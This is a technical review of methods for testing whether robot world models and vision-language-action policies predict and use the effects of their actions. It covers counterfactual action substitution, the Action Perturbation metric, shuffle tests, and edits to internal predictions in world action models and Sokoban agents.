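If a is the null action, Δ is the self-caused effect of a′. Constant errors cancel in the predicted response, so a model that always predicts the cup 4 cm too far to the left can still predict the response perfectly. A model can also forecast ordinary runs almost perfectly while its predicted response is zero.

Most published experiments that substitute actions use separate world models, which predict what follows an observation and an action but do not choose actions. These models take the action as an input, so the experimenter can easily substitute a different action. With a policy, the experimenter must first find where an action enters the computation, and some policies have no such place.

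### Finding out what the other action would have done

In simulation, the experimenter saves the complete state, runs the original action, restores the state, and runs the substitute. The complete state includes more than the positions of the objects. Subramanian (2026), in *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry*, simulated soft objects made of particles and copied every particle's position, velocity, deformation and material constants before each branch. If the simulator uses random numbers, the experimenter also has to restore the random number generator. Running the same action twice from the restored state is a useful check, since the outcomes should be identical. Subramanian reproduced all 2,000 recorded episodes exactly on one computer, but an earlier replay under Linux did not match exactly, so both branches should run on the same system.

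Many video models start each prediction from random noise, so two predictions differ even when the action is the same. When a new action is substituted, some of the apparent response would therefore come from the noise. *Twin Rollouts* (2026) proposes storing the noise and reusing it for both the original and the substituted action, so that only the actions differ.

Restoring a state also provides information that repeated trials cannot. *WhatIf* (2026) gives an example in which one action leads to an outcome U, a random number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. If the other action also leads to U, the choice of action makes no difference. If it leads to −U, the choice reverses the outcome. An experimenter who repeats each action many times cannot tell these cases apart, because each action produces the same spread of outcomes in both, but a simulator can by reusing the same U for both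 actions.

On real hardware, nobody can restore the state exactly. A person can put the cup back to within a few millimetres, but that difference may decide whether the gripper grasps the cup or knocks it over. The reset error can then change the outcome as much as the substituted action does. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, acknowledge that the need for precise resets limits their metric to simulation.

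An experimenter who only needs an average response can randomize actions instead of resetting the scene. In *Learning What Actions Change* (2026), a policy trained on free play proposes an action chunk, software adds random noise to it and logs the noise, and the robot executes the result once. Because the noise does not depend on the scene, if objects tend to end up further right after rightward noise, the noise must be the cause. The method, AFFECT, measures this effect as a covariance between features of the noise and features of the recorded video, and trains a world model to reproduce it. In the simplest case, a video feature changes by β per unit of noise in reality and by β̂ in the model's videos, and the training penalty is proportional to (β − β̂)².

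The researchers then ran several robot policies both in the world model and on real robots. In a setup based on DROID, a robot-arm configuration, AFFECT raised the correlation between the policies' simulated and real success rates from 0.47 to 0.79 for a world model called DreamDojo. This is good evidence that action sensitivity matters in practice. However, the covariance is averaged over scenes, so a model could have the right average response while overestimating the response of free cups and underestimating that of cups against a wall.

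### The Action Perturbation metric

Gaggar and colleagues divide the error in the predicted response by the size of the true response:

AP = ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖

The bars denote the length of a vector. If two actions put the cup 5 cm apart and the model predicts 1 cm in the same direction, the error is 4 cm and AP = 4/5 = 0.8. A perfect model scores 0. A model that ignores the action scores 1 because it predicts no difference between the two outcomes, and a model that predicts 5 cm in the opposite direction scores 2.

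A score of 1 doesn't prove that the model ignores the action, because a model that predicts 10 cm instead of 5 cm also scores 1. The experimenter should therefore report the size of the predicted response alongside AP.

To combine many comparisons, Gaggar and colleagues weight each one by the size of its true response. The weights cancel the denominators, which leaves the total error divided by the total true response:

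AP = Σ‖Δ̂ᵢ − Δᵢ‖ / Σ‖Δᵢ‖

Suppose the true response in another comparison is 1 cm and the model predicts it exactly. The combined score is (4 + 0)/(5 + 1) = 0.67, while a plain average of 0.8 and 0 would be 0.4. Weighting by the true response prevents a model from getting a good score by predicting only the actions that have little effect. It also limits the influence of comparisons in which the true response is nearly zero and the ratio could be very large.

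Gaggar and colleagues applied the metric to TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a learned world model. They froze most of the agent and retrained only the part that predicts the next latent state, the model's internal summary of the scene. They trained each version on 100,000 interactions from one of three sources. In the workspace raster, the robot covered a uniform grid of positions. The imitation data came from an expert policy's runs, and the noise-injected data came from the same kind of runs with random noise of varying size added to each action.

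They tested the versions on two simulated tasks, pushing a cube to a goal and inserting a peg into the side of a box. They took 50 runs that no version had trained on, and from each run they used 86 starting states and eight random changes to the action, which gives 34,400 comparisons per task. Only the first action changed, and the remaining actions played out as before. A linear probe converted the latent states into positions of the gripper and the object for comparison with the simulator. Five steps after a change of size 0.2, the results were:

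| Training data | Push: state error | Push: AP | Peg: state error | Peg: AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace raster | 0.135 | 2.28 | 0.218 | 1.53 |
| Imitation | 0.039 | 0.72 | 0.154 | 1.39 |
| Noise-injected | 0.033 | 0.62 | 0.120 | 0.75 |
| Probe floor | – | 0.37 | – | 0.19 |

The probe floor is the score when the agent's encodings of the true future observations replace its predictions. It measures the probe's own error, so a perfect predictor would score about 0.37 on the pushing task rather than 0.

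Gaggar and colleagues report that the noise-injected version predicted the response to changed actions about 16% better than the imitation version on the pushing task and about 48% better on the peg task. The rounded scores above give gains of 14% and 46%. On the peg task, the imitation version scored worse than a model that ignores the action. The researchers attribute most scores above 1 to predicted responses that are too large, typically two to five times too large.

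On the pushing task, the noise-injected version was better at three to five steps, but worse at one step (1.31 against 0.76) and at ten steps (1.31 against 0.97). On the peg task it was better at every horizon. The one-step peg result is the clearest reason to measure the response separately from state error, because both versions had a state error of 0.025 but their AP scores were 0.65 with noise and 0.89 without.

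### Why expert demonstrations hide the action's role

An expert's action depends on what the expert sees, so a model can often work out the action from the image. Suppose that a push of a centimetres moves the cup a centimetres, and that the expert always pushes by half the remaining distance d to the tray. Consider a model with a weight w between 0 and 1:

predicted movement = w · a + (1 − w) · d/2

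The model uses only the action at w = 1 and only the image at w = 0. In the expert's data a always equals d/2, so every value of w predicts every movement exactly. The training loss is zero for all of these values, so training cannot identify the correct one. But if the experimenter substitutes another push in the same scene, the prediction changes by only w times the true amount, so AP = 1 − w.

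Now suppose that each push includes noise n, so that a = d/2 + n. The model's error is (1 − w)n, and its mean squared error is (1 − w)²σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Only w = 1 gives zero error. But with σ = 0.2 cm, a model that ignores the action (w = 0) has a mean squared error of only 0.04 cm², which may be negligible next to its errors in predicting lighting or the texture of the table.

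Human demonstrators vary their movements, so real demonstrations contain some of this information. But much of the variation is small, and people seldom demonstrate actions that fail, such as pushing the cup away from the tray.

Radha and Goktas (2026) found in *UWM-JEPA* that a model could meet its training objective while ignoring the action. They studied a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an embedding of the future observation instead of its pixels. In their model, a term H₀ advances the latent state regardless of the action, and a term H₁ is multiplied by the action to add its effect. They first trained the model to match the embeddings of recorded futures. By the end of training, H₁ was only about 3% as large as H₀, so the predictions were almost the same for every action. The recorded future already contained the effect of the recorded action, and the loss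 never compared that future with the one another action would have produced.

Radha and Goktas addressed this by training on counterfactual futures. For each training example, they sampled a new action sequence, ran it in the simulator from the current state, and trained the model to predict the result. H₁ then grew to about the same size as H₀, with a ratio of 1.00 ± 0.15 across three training runs.

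The retrained model had to predict whether a hidden velocity would be positive five steps later, a question that a constant answer gets right 53% of the time. It was right 77.0% of the time with the correct actions, 73.3% with no action, 68.5% with shuffled actions and 63.9% with wrong ones. This is the order expected of a model that uses actions properly, but most of its advantage over a constant answer remained when it received no action. A comparison model with a recurrent network (an LSTM), trained on the same kind of counterfactual futures, gave the same answer to all 500 test questions whatever the action. Counterfactual targets therefore do not guarantee that a model learns to use the action.

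### What shuffling the actions shows

A simpler test needs no simulator. The experimenter shuffles the actions across examples, so that each observation comes with an action from another example, and checks whether the predictions get worse. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CheckVLA*, include an action-shuffled control in their test of a separate predictor that monitors a policy. Karim and Chlon (2026), in *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written*, report such tests on three robotics datasets and a physics simulation called iPhyRE. They ranked candidate futures by similarity to the prediction and recorded the average rank of the true future, so lower is better:

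| Dataset | No action input | Correct actions | Shuffled actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHA | 186.2 | 97.7 | 635.8 |
| LIBERO-10 | 80.9 | 49.6 | 55.5 |
| PushT | 179.9 | 349.9 | 547.7 |
| iPhyRE | 172.6 | 31.3 | 173.9 |

If shuffling the actions makes the predictions much worse, the model uses its action input. The ALOHA and iPhyRE results clearly show this drop. On LIBERO-10, shuffling made hardly any difference, and the model with shuffled actions still did better than the model with no action input, so most of the benefit of the action input there did not depend on supplying the right action.

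The PushT result shows that a model can use an action without predicting its effect well. Shuffling the actions made the model's predictions worse, so it relied on them. But even with the correct actions, it did much worse than a model that received no actions.

A shuffle test scores every prediction against the recorded future, which followed the original action, so it never measures whether the prediction for the new action is correct. Suppose the recorded push moved the cup 2 cm and the shuffled push would move it 3 cm. A perfect model would predict 3 cm and be scored as 1 cm off, while a model that exaggerates the difference between pushes might predict 5 cm and be scored as 3 cm off. Shuffling raises the exaggerating model's measured error more, so that model appears more sensitive to actions, although its prediction is worse. Shuffling also creates combinations that never occur in training,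 such as a closing gripper far from any object, and a model may fail on these because they are unfamiliar.

Karim and Chlon also distinguish a model that reads the action input from one that represents the commanded movement. The same command can be written as a target joint position or as an offset from the current position. Given the current position, each form determines the other exactly. Karim and Chlon trained a predictor on target positions and used it to pick the action that would reach a goal from 32 candidates. It chose correctly 53.1% of the time, but only 15.4% when they wrote the same commands as offsets. Guessing would be correct 3.1% of the time. A substituted action must therefore have the same format and scaling as the actions in training, or the model may fail because of the notation.

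### Actions with invisible effects

A shuffle test can also leave a good model's predictions no worse, because the substituted action may have no visible effect. Subramanian tested this with a small joint-embedding model. In the training data, a simulated actuator pushed a soft disk or bar and received a new command every three observations. The observations were 64 × 64 grids of the object's density and velocity.

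Subramanian restored the simulator state at 3,000 points and replaced the recorded command with one from another episode. The particles always moved differently, but in 41.5% of cases the next observation was identical. A perfect model should predict the same observation for both commands in those cases, so a test that included them would wrongly count accurate predictions as insensitivity to the action.

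The model also performed badly when the effects were visible. In the 579 cases with the largest differences between observations, Subramanian compared the squared change in the model's prediction with the squared change in the embedding of the true outcome. The median ratio was 0.0051 in one trained model and 0.0217 in another, so the predicted change was about 7% and 15% as long as the true one (the square roots of those ratios). Even with a perfect direction, changes of those lengths would have AP scores of about 0.93 and 0.85 in the embedding space.

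The model's predictions responded to changes in the encoded state much more than to changes in the action. Subramanian shifted the encoded state by as much as the true outcome had shifted, and compared the effect with that of replacing the action. The squared change in the prediction was 190 times as large for the state shift in one trained model and 53 times as large in the other. At the moments when the command changed, replacing it altered the forecast error by less than 0.04% in each of four trained models.

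These commands did not depend on the scene, so the expert-demonstration problem does not explain the result. More likely, the commands had too little effect. The median change in position after one step was less than a thousandth of a pixel, so a model could ignore the commands with almost no increase in training loss. Subramanian notes that the simulator's heavy damping and coarse observations may have contributed to this, and that training with stronger effects would help determine how much.

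### Passing the test with geometry alone

Bae and Kim (2026), in *Do Occupancy World Models Really Follow Actions?*, tested models that forecast occupancy for self-driving cars. Occupancy is a three-dimensional grid that records what fills each part of the space around the car. The action is the car's own future path. A driving log contains only one path through each scene, so Bae and Kim generated new paths by changing the car's speed and steering. They sorted these paths into groups of 450 by how unusual they were compared with the training data.

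They produced the correct outcomes without a simulator. They took the recorded future and recalculated how it would look from the car's position on the new path. This works for buildings and parked cars, but it assumes that other road users would not react to the change. The scores below are mean intersection over union, in which the overlap between the predicted and true volumes is divided by their combined volume and averaged over object types, so higher is better:

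| Model | Recorded path | Common new path | Rare new path | Path outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOME | 27.1 | 23.2 | 11.8 | 7.9 |
| I²-World | 39.7 | 34.8 | 32.2 | 23.1 |
| ReCast | 37.4 | 37.8 | 34.6 | 31.1 |
| Rigid propagation | 33.8 | 36.2 | 35.6 | 35.9 |

The scores for recorded paths average over different forecast times and scenes, so the rankings within each column are more informative than changes along a row. I²-World does best on recorded paths, but Bae and Kim's own model, ReCast, does better on all the new ones. In a separate test, replacing a path with another from the same group lowered the accuracy of every learned model, so their predictions all depended at least partly on the action.

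The last row, rigid propagation, shows that a method can score well on this test without training or predicting any events. It shifts the last observed grid to match the car's new position, and it scores higher than every learned model on the rare paths and on those outside the training range. It does well because the correct answers came from a similar geometric calculation. It scores zero in regions the car had not yet observed, where ReCast makes some correct predictions.

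A robot model could take a similar shortcut by calculating the gripper's position from the command without predicting its effect on the cup. Suppose two actions lead to gripper positions 10 cm apart and cup positions 5 cm apart. A model that predicts the gripper perfectly but ignores the effect on the cup has an error of 5 cm. The total response is √(10² + 5²) = 11.2 cm, so AP = 5/11.2 = 0.45, which looks respectable. For the cup alone, AP = 5/5 = 1. Gaggar and colleagues suggest reporting separate scores for the robot and the objects, and a test of action-effect prediction needs the score for the objects.

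### Where an action can enter a policy

The scores of separate world models do not show how well any policy predicts the effects of its actions. But the reasons those models fail also apply to policies, because engineers usually train VLAs and WAMs on demonstrations, in which the image often reveals the action. As with world models, an experimenter who tests a policy should confirm that the substituted action has a visible effect, measure the error of any probe, and score the objects separately from the arm.

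Some systems add a prediction head that takes an action as input. In *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* (2026), the head receives a VLA's representation of the current scene and a proposed action chunk, and predicts the VLA's representation after the robot executes part of the chunk. The experimenter can supply a different chunk, simulate it, and compare the prediction with the representation of the simulated outcome. According to the paper, training the head to match recorded futures may let it ignore the actions, so the paper adds a loss that requires the prediction for the executed actions to be closer to the recorded future, by a fixed margin, than the prediction for alternative actions. This pushes the two predictions apart but does not train the alternative prediction to be correct. If the alternative actions would actually move the cup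 2 cm to the left, a prediction that they move it 2 cm to the right could satisfy the loss equally well.

Even if such a head responds correctly, the head itself may have learned the effects of actions, rather than the policy. The same is true of Jeong and colleagues' probe, so the head needs the same comparison with features from a plain vision encoder.

Models that generate video and actions together usually start from random noise for both and remove it in steps. To substitute an action chunk the policy did not choose, the experimenter inserts it without noise, keeps it fixed, and lets the model remove noise only from the video. According to *CtrlWAM* (2026), two earlier systems, UWM and UVA, support predicting video from a given action chunk in this way.

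*Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares designs that differ in how actions can affect the predicted video. In one, the video part cannot read the action part, so substituting actions cannot change the predicted video. In another, the video part reads the actions but receives only noisy ones during training, so a clean substitute is at the edge of its training distribution. The paper's own model, OneWM, is also trained on examples in which some or all of the actions are clean, and it can predict video for a specified chunk of actions.

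OneWM succeeded on 59.3% of trials in LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark with altered scenes, against 53.4% for the design that hides actions from the video, so learning to predict the results of specified actions seems to help the policy. But the specified actions came from demonstrations, and a model could meet much of the training objective by inferring them from the image. Su and colleagues also measure video quality mainly by comparing predictions with the recorded outcome of the recorded action. They separately evaluate action-dependent motion in the predicted videos, which is closer to a substitution test.

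No published test seems to compare a WAM's responses to substituted chunks with outcomes from restored simulator states. *Cycle WAM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a shared network does not by itself make actions and predicted video agree. The researchers train their model to convert actions into video and video into actions, and to reconstruct a video from the actions it inferred from that video. Its predictions had a pixel error 9.65% lower than UWM's, but the researchers state that this comparison does not measure sensitivity to substituted actions. *Kairos* (2026), which describes another WAM, lists such a test as future work and proposes checking whether the model ranks alternative actions correctly.

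The video part of such a test could follow *UniAction* (2026), which worked outside robot policies. It fixed the first frame and the text prompt, changed only the action, and generated 410 videos. For example, it reversed forces or replaced a moving pose with a stationary one. It then scored whether the motion in the video matched the specified action. This method needs no restored state, but it measures whether the video matches the command, not whether it shows the outcome the command would have had. A video in which the gripper moves left as commanded but the cup passes through it could still score well.

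Fixing the chunk also runs a joint model in a different mode than when it controls a robot. The model may predict correctly for a clean chunk but generate a video that does not match its own actions when it generates both at once. To check this, the experimenter can let the model generate video and actions together, then fix those actions and generate the video again. If the cup moves left in one video and stays still in the other, the model did not use its prediction of the action's effect while choosing the action.

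Experimenters can also substitute actions in a policy that outputs them as tokens. OpenVLA outputs each action as seven tokens, conditioning each token on the earlier ones. An experimenter can replace the tokens for a move to the right with tokens for a move to the left, then probe the hidden states that follow. Those states will contain the forced command, so the probe must test for the predicted outcome rather than just the command. Placing a cup against a fixed block helps distinguish the two, because the command alone then doesn't determine where the cup goes.

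No one appears to have published a forced-token test of this kind for an ordinary VLA, and OpenVLA may be a poor candidate. Its call ends once it has written the seventh token, so a prediction of what the complete action will do would be of little use to the network. WorldVLA would be a better candidate because, according to Su and colleagues, it alternates image tokens with action tokens and predicts the next image from the action. Forcing its action tokens would change the input to a prediction it already makes.

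Policies such as π0.5 start with a noisy action chunk and refine it over several passes. Because they take the chunk as input, an experimenter can substitute a different one. They don't output a prediction of the action's outcome, so the experimenter needs a probe to find any prediction they make internally.

Other policies have no action input for the experimenter to replace. OpenVLA-OFT computes a whole chunk of actions in a single pass, and UniPi generates its video before it works out the actions. The experimenter can still vary the instruction or edit the hidden states, but neither changes the action alone. If such a network evaluates the consequences of possible movements internally, action substitution cannot detect it.

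## Altering the predicted future to see whether the action changes

To test whether a policy uses its prediction to decide how to move, an experimenter changes only the prediction inside the policy, keeps the camera images and the instruction the same, and measures whether the robot's actions and success rate change. Substituting an action can show that the prediction depends on the action, but not that the policy uses the prediction.

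### Why a policy may contain a prediction and not use it

Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, the cup's present position h₁ and its position h₂ one second from now, and the later layers compute the arm's movement from h₁ alone. A probe can recover the future position perfectly from h₂, but replacing h₂ with any other value doesn't change the arm's movement.

To measure the influence of an edit d to a hidden state h, the experimenter compares the actions that the rest of the policy computes with and without the edit:

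effect(d) = ‖π(h + d) − π(h)‖

Here π(h) is the action chunk that follows from h. If the policy uses random noise, both runs must start from the same noise, as with substituted actions.

Experimenters often use a probe to choose the edit, which can produce a false positive. If most cups in the probe's training data stood still, h₁ and h₂ were usually equal, and the probe for the future position could learn their average, 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂. The smallest edit that raises this estimate by 2 cm adds 2 cm to both numbers. The arm then reaches 2 cm further because the edit also changed the present position, but the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the policy uses its prediction. Training the probe on moving cups, whose present and future positions differ, reduces this risk. The experimenter can also check that the edit doesn't change the output of a separate probe for the present position.

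### Controls for an intervention

Any large enough change to a hidden state will alter a policy's action, whatever the change represents. The experimenter should therefore compare an edit to the predicted future with edits of equal size in several random directions, because some random directions affect the action much more than others.

The experimenter also needs edits that should have no effect on the action. For example, changing the predicted colour of a distant wall should not alter how the robot grasps a cup. In some WAMs, the action part of the network cannot read the part that generates video. Editing the generated video in such a model should leave the actions exactly the same, and any difference means the edit has leaked into another part of the computation.

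An edit can also replace the prediction with a specific alternative, which is more informative than damaging it. A robot may fail for many reasons when noise is added to its predicted video. If the experimenter instead changes the cup's predicted destination from the tray to a bowl, and the robot carries the cup to the bowl, damage is unlikely to explain the new action.

If the edit does not change the action, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may hold a second, unedited copy of the prediction or recompute it from the camera image in a later layer. Editing several layers, or repeating the edit at every step, can therefore help. The experimenter should also measure the actions and the success rate separately, because a robot that receives a new image after each action chunk can often correct a small error, while an equally small error during a grasp may cause it to drop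 the cup.

### Corrupting and reversing the future in WAMs

WAMs are convenient for this kind of test because the experimenter knows where the generated future is. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of a WAM that share an architecture and training procedure but differ in how information can flow between video and actions. Four of these versions form two matched pairs. In the first, a joint design generates video and actions together, and its counterpart generates them without letting the action part read the video. In the second, a bidirectional design lets each part read the other, and its counterpart lets only the video part read the actions.

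These policies were tested in two simulated settings. The first, RoboCasa-GR1, contains 24 tabletop tasks for a two-handed humanoid, and the test conditions resembled the training data. In the second, policies were trained on LIBERO and tested on LIBERO-Plus, which changes features such as camera position, lighting and object layout. This kind of change between training and testing is called distribution shift.

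The policies with access to the generated future had success rates 16.14 and 14.93 points higher than their counterparts on LIBERO-Plus, but 2.33 and 4.00 points lower on RoboCasa-GR1. Because the policies were trained separately, access to the future may have changed what each one learned. Tang and colleagues therefore also edited the generated future inside the joint and bidirectional policies after training.

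Each future consisted of two slots, which held compressed representations of successive parts of the video. One edit corrupted the content by mixing each slot with fixed noise at a strength of 0.10, 0.25 or 0.50, while preserving the mean and variance of each channel. The other reversed time by swapping the two slots during the last 25%, the last 50% or all of the denoising process. Neither edit touched the slot for the current camera image. The strongest versions had these effects:

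| Edit and measurement | Familiar conditions (RoboCasa-GR1) | Distribution shift (LIBERO-Plus) |
|---|---|---|
| Content corruption: change in actions | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Content corruption: loss of success | Not substantial | Not substantial |
| Time reversal: change in actions | 2.30–2.41% | 12.79–14.36% |
| Time reversal: loss of success | 6.08–11.08 points | 24.24–32.37 points |

Tang and colleagues report drops in success rate with a percent sign, but the drops appear to be in percentage points. Elsewhere they describe a rise from 77.33% to 79.84% as a gain of 2.51%, which is the difference in percentage points. The relative gain would be 3.2%.

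The reversal result is good evidence that the generated future influences the actions while the robot is running, because the weights, the image and the instruction stayed the same. The influence was much larger under distribution shift. This fits the matched-pair comparison, where access to the generated future helped only under shift. In a familiar scene, the current image is probably enough to select a practised movement.

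Tang and colleagues conclude that the policies rely mainly on the temporal organisation of the future and tolerate errors in its exact content. The experiment supports the first part better than the second. Corruption at a strength of 0.50 leaves part of the original future in place, and a network that learned to generate video by removing noise is probably good at tolerating noise. A swap instead puts later events before earlier ones, which the network would rarely have seen in training, so part of the damage may come from unfamiliarity. Replacing both slots with the future from a different scene, in the correct order, would help distinguish these explanations. If the order matters but the content doesn't, that replacement should also have little effect.

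How much the predicted future matters may also vary within a task. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Use Imagination*, ran a joint WAM on a physical two-armed robot in five long tasks, with 100 trials each. They perturbed the near, middle or distant part of the generated future and measured how much the completion rate of each stage fell. The middle and distant parts mattered more while the robot was searching for or approaching an object, and the near part mattered more during grasping, placing and handovers. This pattern suggests that the edits did more than disturb the network in a general way, since otherwise the same part of the future would probably have mattered most at every stage.

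A predicted future can change a policy's action without improving it. *Utility-WAM* (2026) measures the difference between the actions a WAM produces with and without a generated future. This difference provided essential guidance on long tasks, was largely redundant on standard ones, and caused severe failures on tasks that needed precision. A fall in success after an edit shows that the policy used its prediction, but a policy can also use a bad prediction, and damaging a bad prediction might improve the robot's performance.

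### Policies that skip the future at run time

If a WAM works equally well without generating the future at run time, the benefit of video prediction may come from training. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests this by training a network on both video and actions while preventing the action part from reading future video. At run time, the policy processes the current image once and generates only actions. The paper compares it with a version that generates video and actions together, a version that generates the video first, and a control with the same architecture but no video training.

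On RoboTwin, a benchmark of two-armed tasks, Fast-WAM succeeded in 91.8% of trials. The versions that generated a future succeeded in 90.6% and 91.3%, and the control without video training in 83.8%. On LIBERO, the scores in the same order were 97.6%, 98.5%, 98.0% and 93.5%. In a towel-folding task on a real robot, success fell to 10% without video training. Fast-WAM computed its actions in 190 milliseconds, compared with 810 for the version that generated the video first.

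Fast-WAM and the joint version had overall scores within about a point of each other, but their success rates differed on individual tasks. In RoboTwin's clean scenes, Fast-WAM opened a microwave in 62% of trials, compared with 3% for the joint version, and hung up a mug in 58%, compared with 71% for the joint version.

Video training can help a policy that never generates video because it improves the features the policy uses to choose actions. To predict the next frames, a network has to encode where the objects are, how they are moving and which one the instruction refers to. The action part needs the same information and, after training, can read it from the features of the current image. On this account, removing the prediction at run time does little harm to performance.

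But familiar tasks were a weak test of whether the run-time future matters. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, used Yuan and colleagues' architecture and training settings, and compared policies that differed only in whether the action part could read future video tokens. The success rates on LIBERO tasks were as follows:

| Test | Can read the future | Cannot read the future |
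|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 97.75% | 96.85% |
| Distribution shift (LIBERO-Plus) | 67.72% | 53.75% |
| Only 10 demonstrations per task | 96.95% | 88.50% |
| Unseen tasks | 6.25% | 2.10% |
| Unseen tasks, after training on video of them without actions | 69.90% | 5.90% |

*Faster-WAM* (2026) reports a similar result. In a robustness test, a model that keeps a predicted future at run time had a success rate of 73.57%, compared with 49.14% for Fast-WAM. Yuan and colleagues' finding therefore seems to hold for familiar tasks but not for new conditions.

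Zhou and colleagues then tested how much of the future the policy needs. A WAM of this type normally runs its video part ten times, removing some noise each time. They stopped the video part of one trained model early, and the action part kept reading the same features for the remaining steps. In four tests on one group of LIBERO tasks, a single pass beat the policy without a predicted future by 26.44, 8.2, 13.4 and 89.8 points, and the nine further passes added at most 1.8 points.

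At the first pass, the future tokens are pure noise, so the policy seems to benefit from a future that contains no information. The training objective suggests an explanation. The video part learns to output ε − y, where ε is the noise and y is the true future in compressed form. When its input for the future is only ε, the output with the lowest expected squared error is:

ε − E[y | current image, instruction]

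To produce this, the network has to estimate the average future that follows from the current image and the instruction, so its hidden states may contain a prediction before any recognisable picture appears. If cups in similar scenes go to the left tray half the time and to the right tray otherwise, this prediction would be a blur of both, and later passes would settle on one. For most of these tasks, the image and instruction probably determine the outcome well enough for the average to be useful.

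*CtrlWAM* cites a similar result for another system, DIDO, whose success rate on LIBERO was 97.7% with features from the first denoising step and 98.4% with features from all four. These results also fit Tang and colleagues' finding that noise in the generated content has little effect. Blurring the final video probably does not remove the prediction, since the action part can use features from before the video became clear.

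Zhou and colleagues replaced the noisy future tokens with zeros or with learned vectors. Performance under distribution shift fell from 87.5% to 65.3% with zeros and 59.8% with learned vectors. They attribute the drop to the video backbone having been pretrained on noisy video but never on these substitutes. The drop therefore doesn't prove that the noisy tokens supported a prediction, because the replacements also gave the network an input it could not handle.

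### Redirecting the plans of Sokoban agents

The most complete interventions on internal predictions come from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which an agent pushes boxes around a grid onto target squares. The agent cannot pull boxes, so a wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Researchers have studied recurrent networks that learned the game by reinforcement learning, with rewards for good play but no model of the rules. Each network runs its three layers three times before each move. Its memory has the same layout as the board, so the numbers at each position mostly concern the corresponding square.

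*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes to predict the agent's future behavior from this memory. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would ever push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Both were far more accurate than probes trained on the board itself.

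Each probe has a vector w for every possible answer, such as "left" or "never". To change the plan, the researchers added the relevant vector to the memory g at a square:

g′ = g + w

They tested this in 400 levels with a short route and a long route to the goal. In 200 of them the agent could walk either route, and in the other 200 it could push a box along either. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one, and counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors from randomly initialised probes, scaled to about the same length.

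After edits to its own path, the agent took the long route in 94.6%, 90.1% and 98.8% of levels, depending on the layer, compared with 33.7%, 29.8% and 27.8% for random vectors. Edits to a box's route had success rates of 56.2%, 72.7% and 80.6%, compared with 31.5%, 30.9% and 4.1% for random vectors. The random results had standard deviations of up to 38 points, so a single random vector would have been a poor control.

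These edits specified what the agent should do instead, and the agent usually did it. Tang and colleagues corrupted and reversed the predicted future, which could show only that altering it affected the actions.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a similar study at about the same time on much harder levels. Their edit made the smallest change that raised a probe's score to a chosen value α:

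h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

Here h is the hidden state and p is the probe's vector. If h·p is already above α, the edit does nothing. The researchers measured how well each probe predicted the future and how often editing with it changed the agent's behaviour to match the edit. The prediction scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

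| Probe target | Prediction score | Average effect of the edit | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of future box pushes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's future moves | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to push | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case figures for box pushes count an edit as successful if it can redirect the box in at least one other direction that isn't an obvious dead end. The agent often resisted edits that would have trapped a box, and in most cases it returned to a better plan once the researchers stopped editing.

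The probe for the next box predicted the future fairly well, but edits based on it seldom changed the agent's behaviour. Probing alone would have suggested that the network uses this information. Bush and colleagues had much more success changing the agent's path than this table shows. They used simple levels with two routes that both led to a solution and repeated the edits at every step, whereas the 2024 study measured individual changes of direction in difficult levels where many alternatives were bad.

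Later work shows that an edit can also have a weak effect because of the probe used to make it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that individual memory channels directly represent future movements, so they could edit the channels without a probe. Edits to the channels for the agent's moves succeeded in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for edits using the earlier probe. They add that 53.2% may be too low, because these channels affect the agent only when it isn't pushing a box and they did not exclude cases where it was.

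In the same study, the researchers tested whether the agent needs these channels. They erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute it from the current board. Erasing the 59 channels that represent paths cut the share of solved levels by 57.6%, while erasing 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut it by 41.3%.

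Some of the network's weights build its plan by extending a path from one square to the next in the direction of a push, and others stop the path at walls and other obstacles. The researchers describe these weights as part of a learned transition model because they encode how each action changes a position. When the researchers multiplied the weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

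Nobody seems to have published an equivalent study of a robot policy. It would be harder, because a cup can move in any direction and by any distance, and a VLA's hidden states don't correspond neatly to positions on a table. Many VLAs also keep no memory between calls, so the experimenter would have to edit the plan again at each call.

### Steering the activations of VLAs

Researchers have altered the hidden states of VLAs, though mostly to control how the robot moves. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) found directions in hidden states that correspond to words for concepts such as speed and direction of movement, and showed that these influence which action the policy selects. By strengthening them while the robot ran, they changed the behaviour of π0 and OpenVLA in simulation and on a physical arm, without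 further training.

In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues found that a linear probe separates action-related features poorly in OpenVLA but recovers them accurately in π0.5. They could then steer π0.5 reliably. This is consistent with Häon and colleagues' success with OpenVLA, because a direction can influence an action even if no single linear probe reads that action well.

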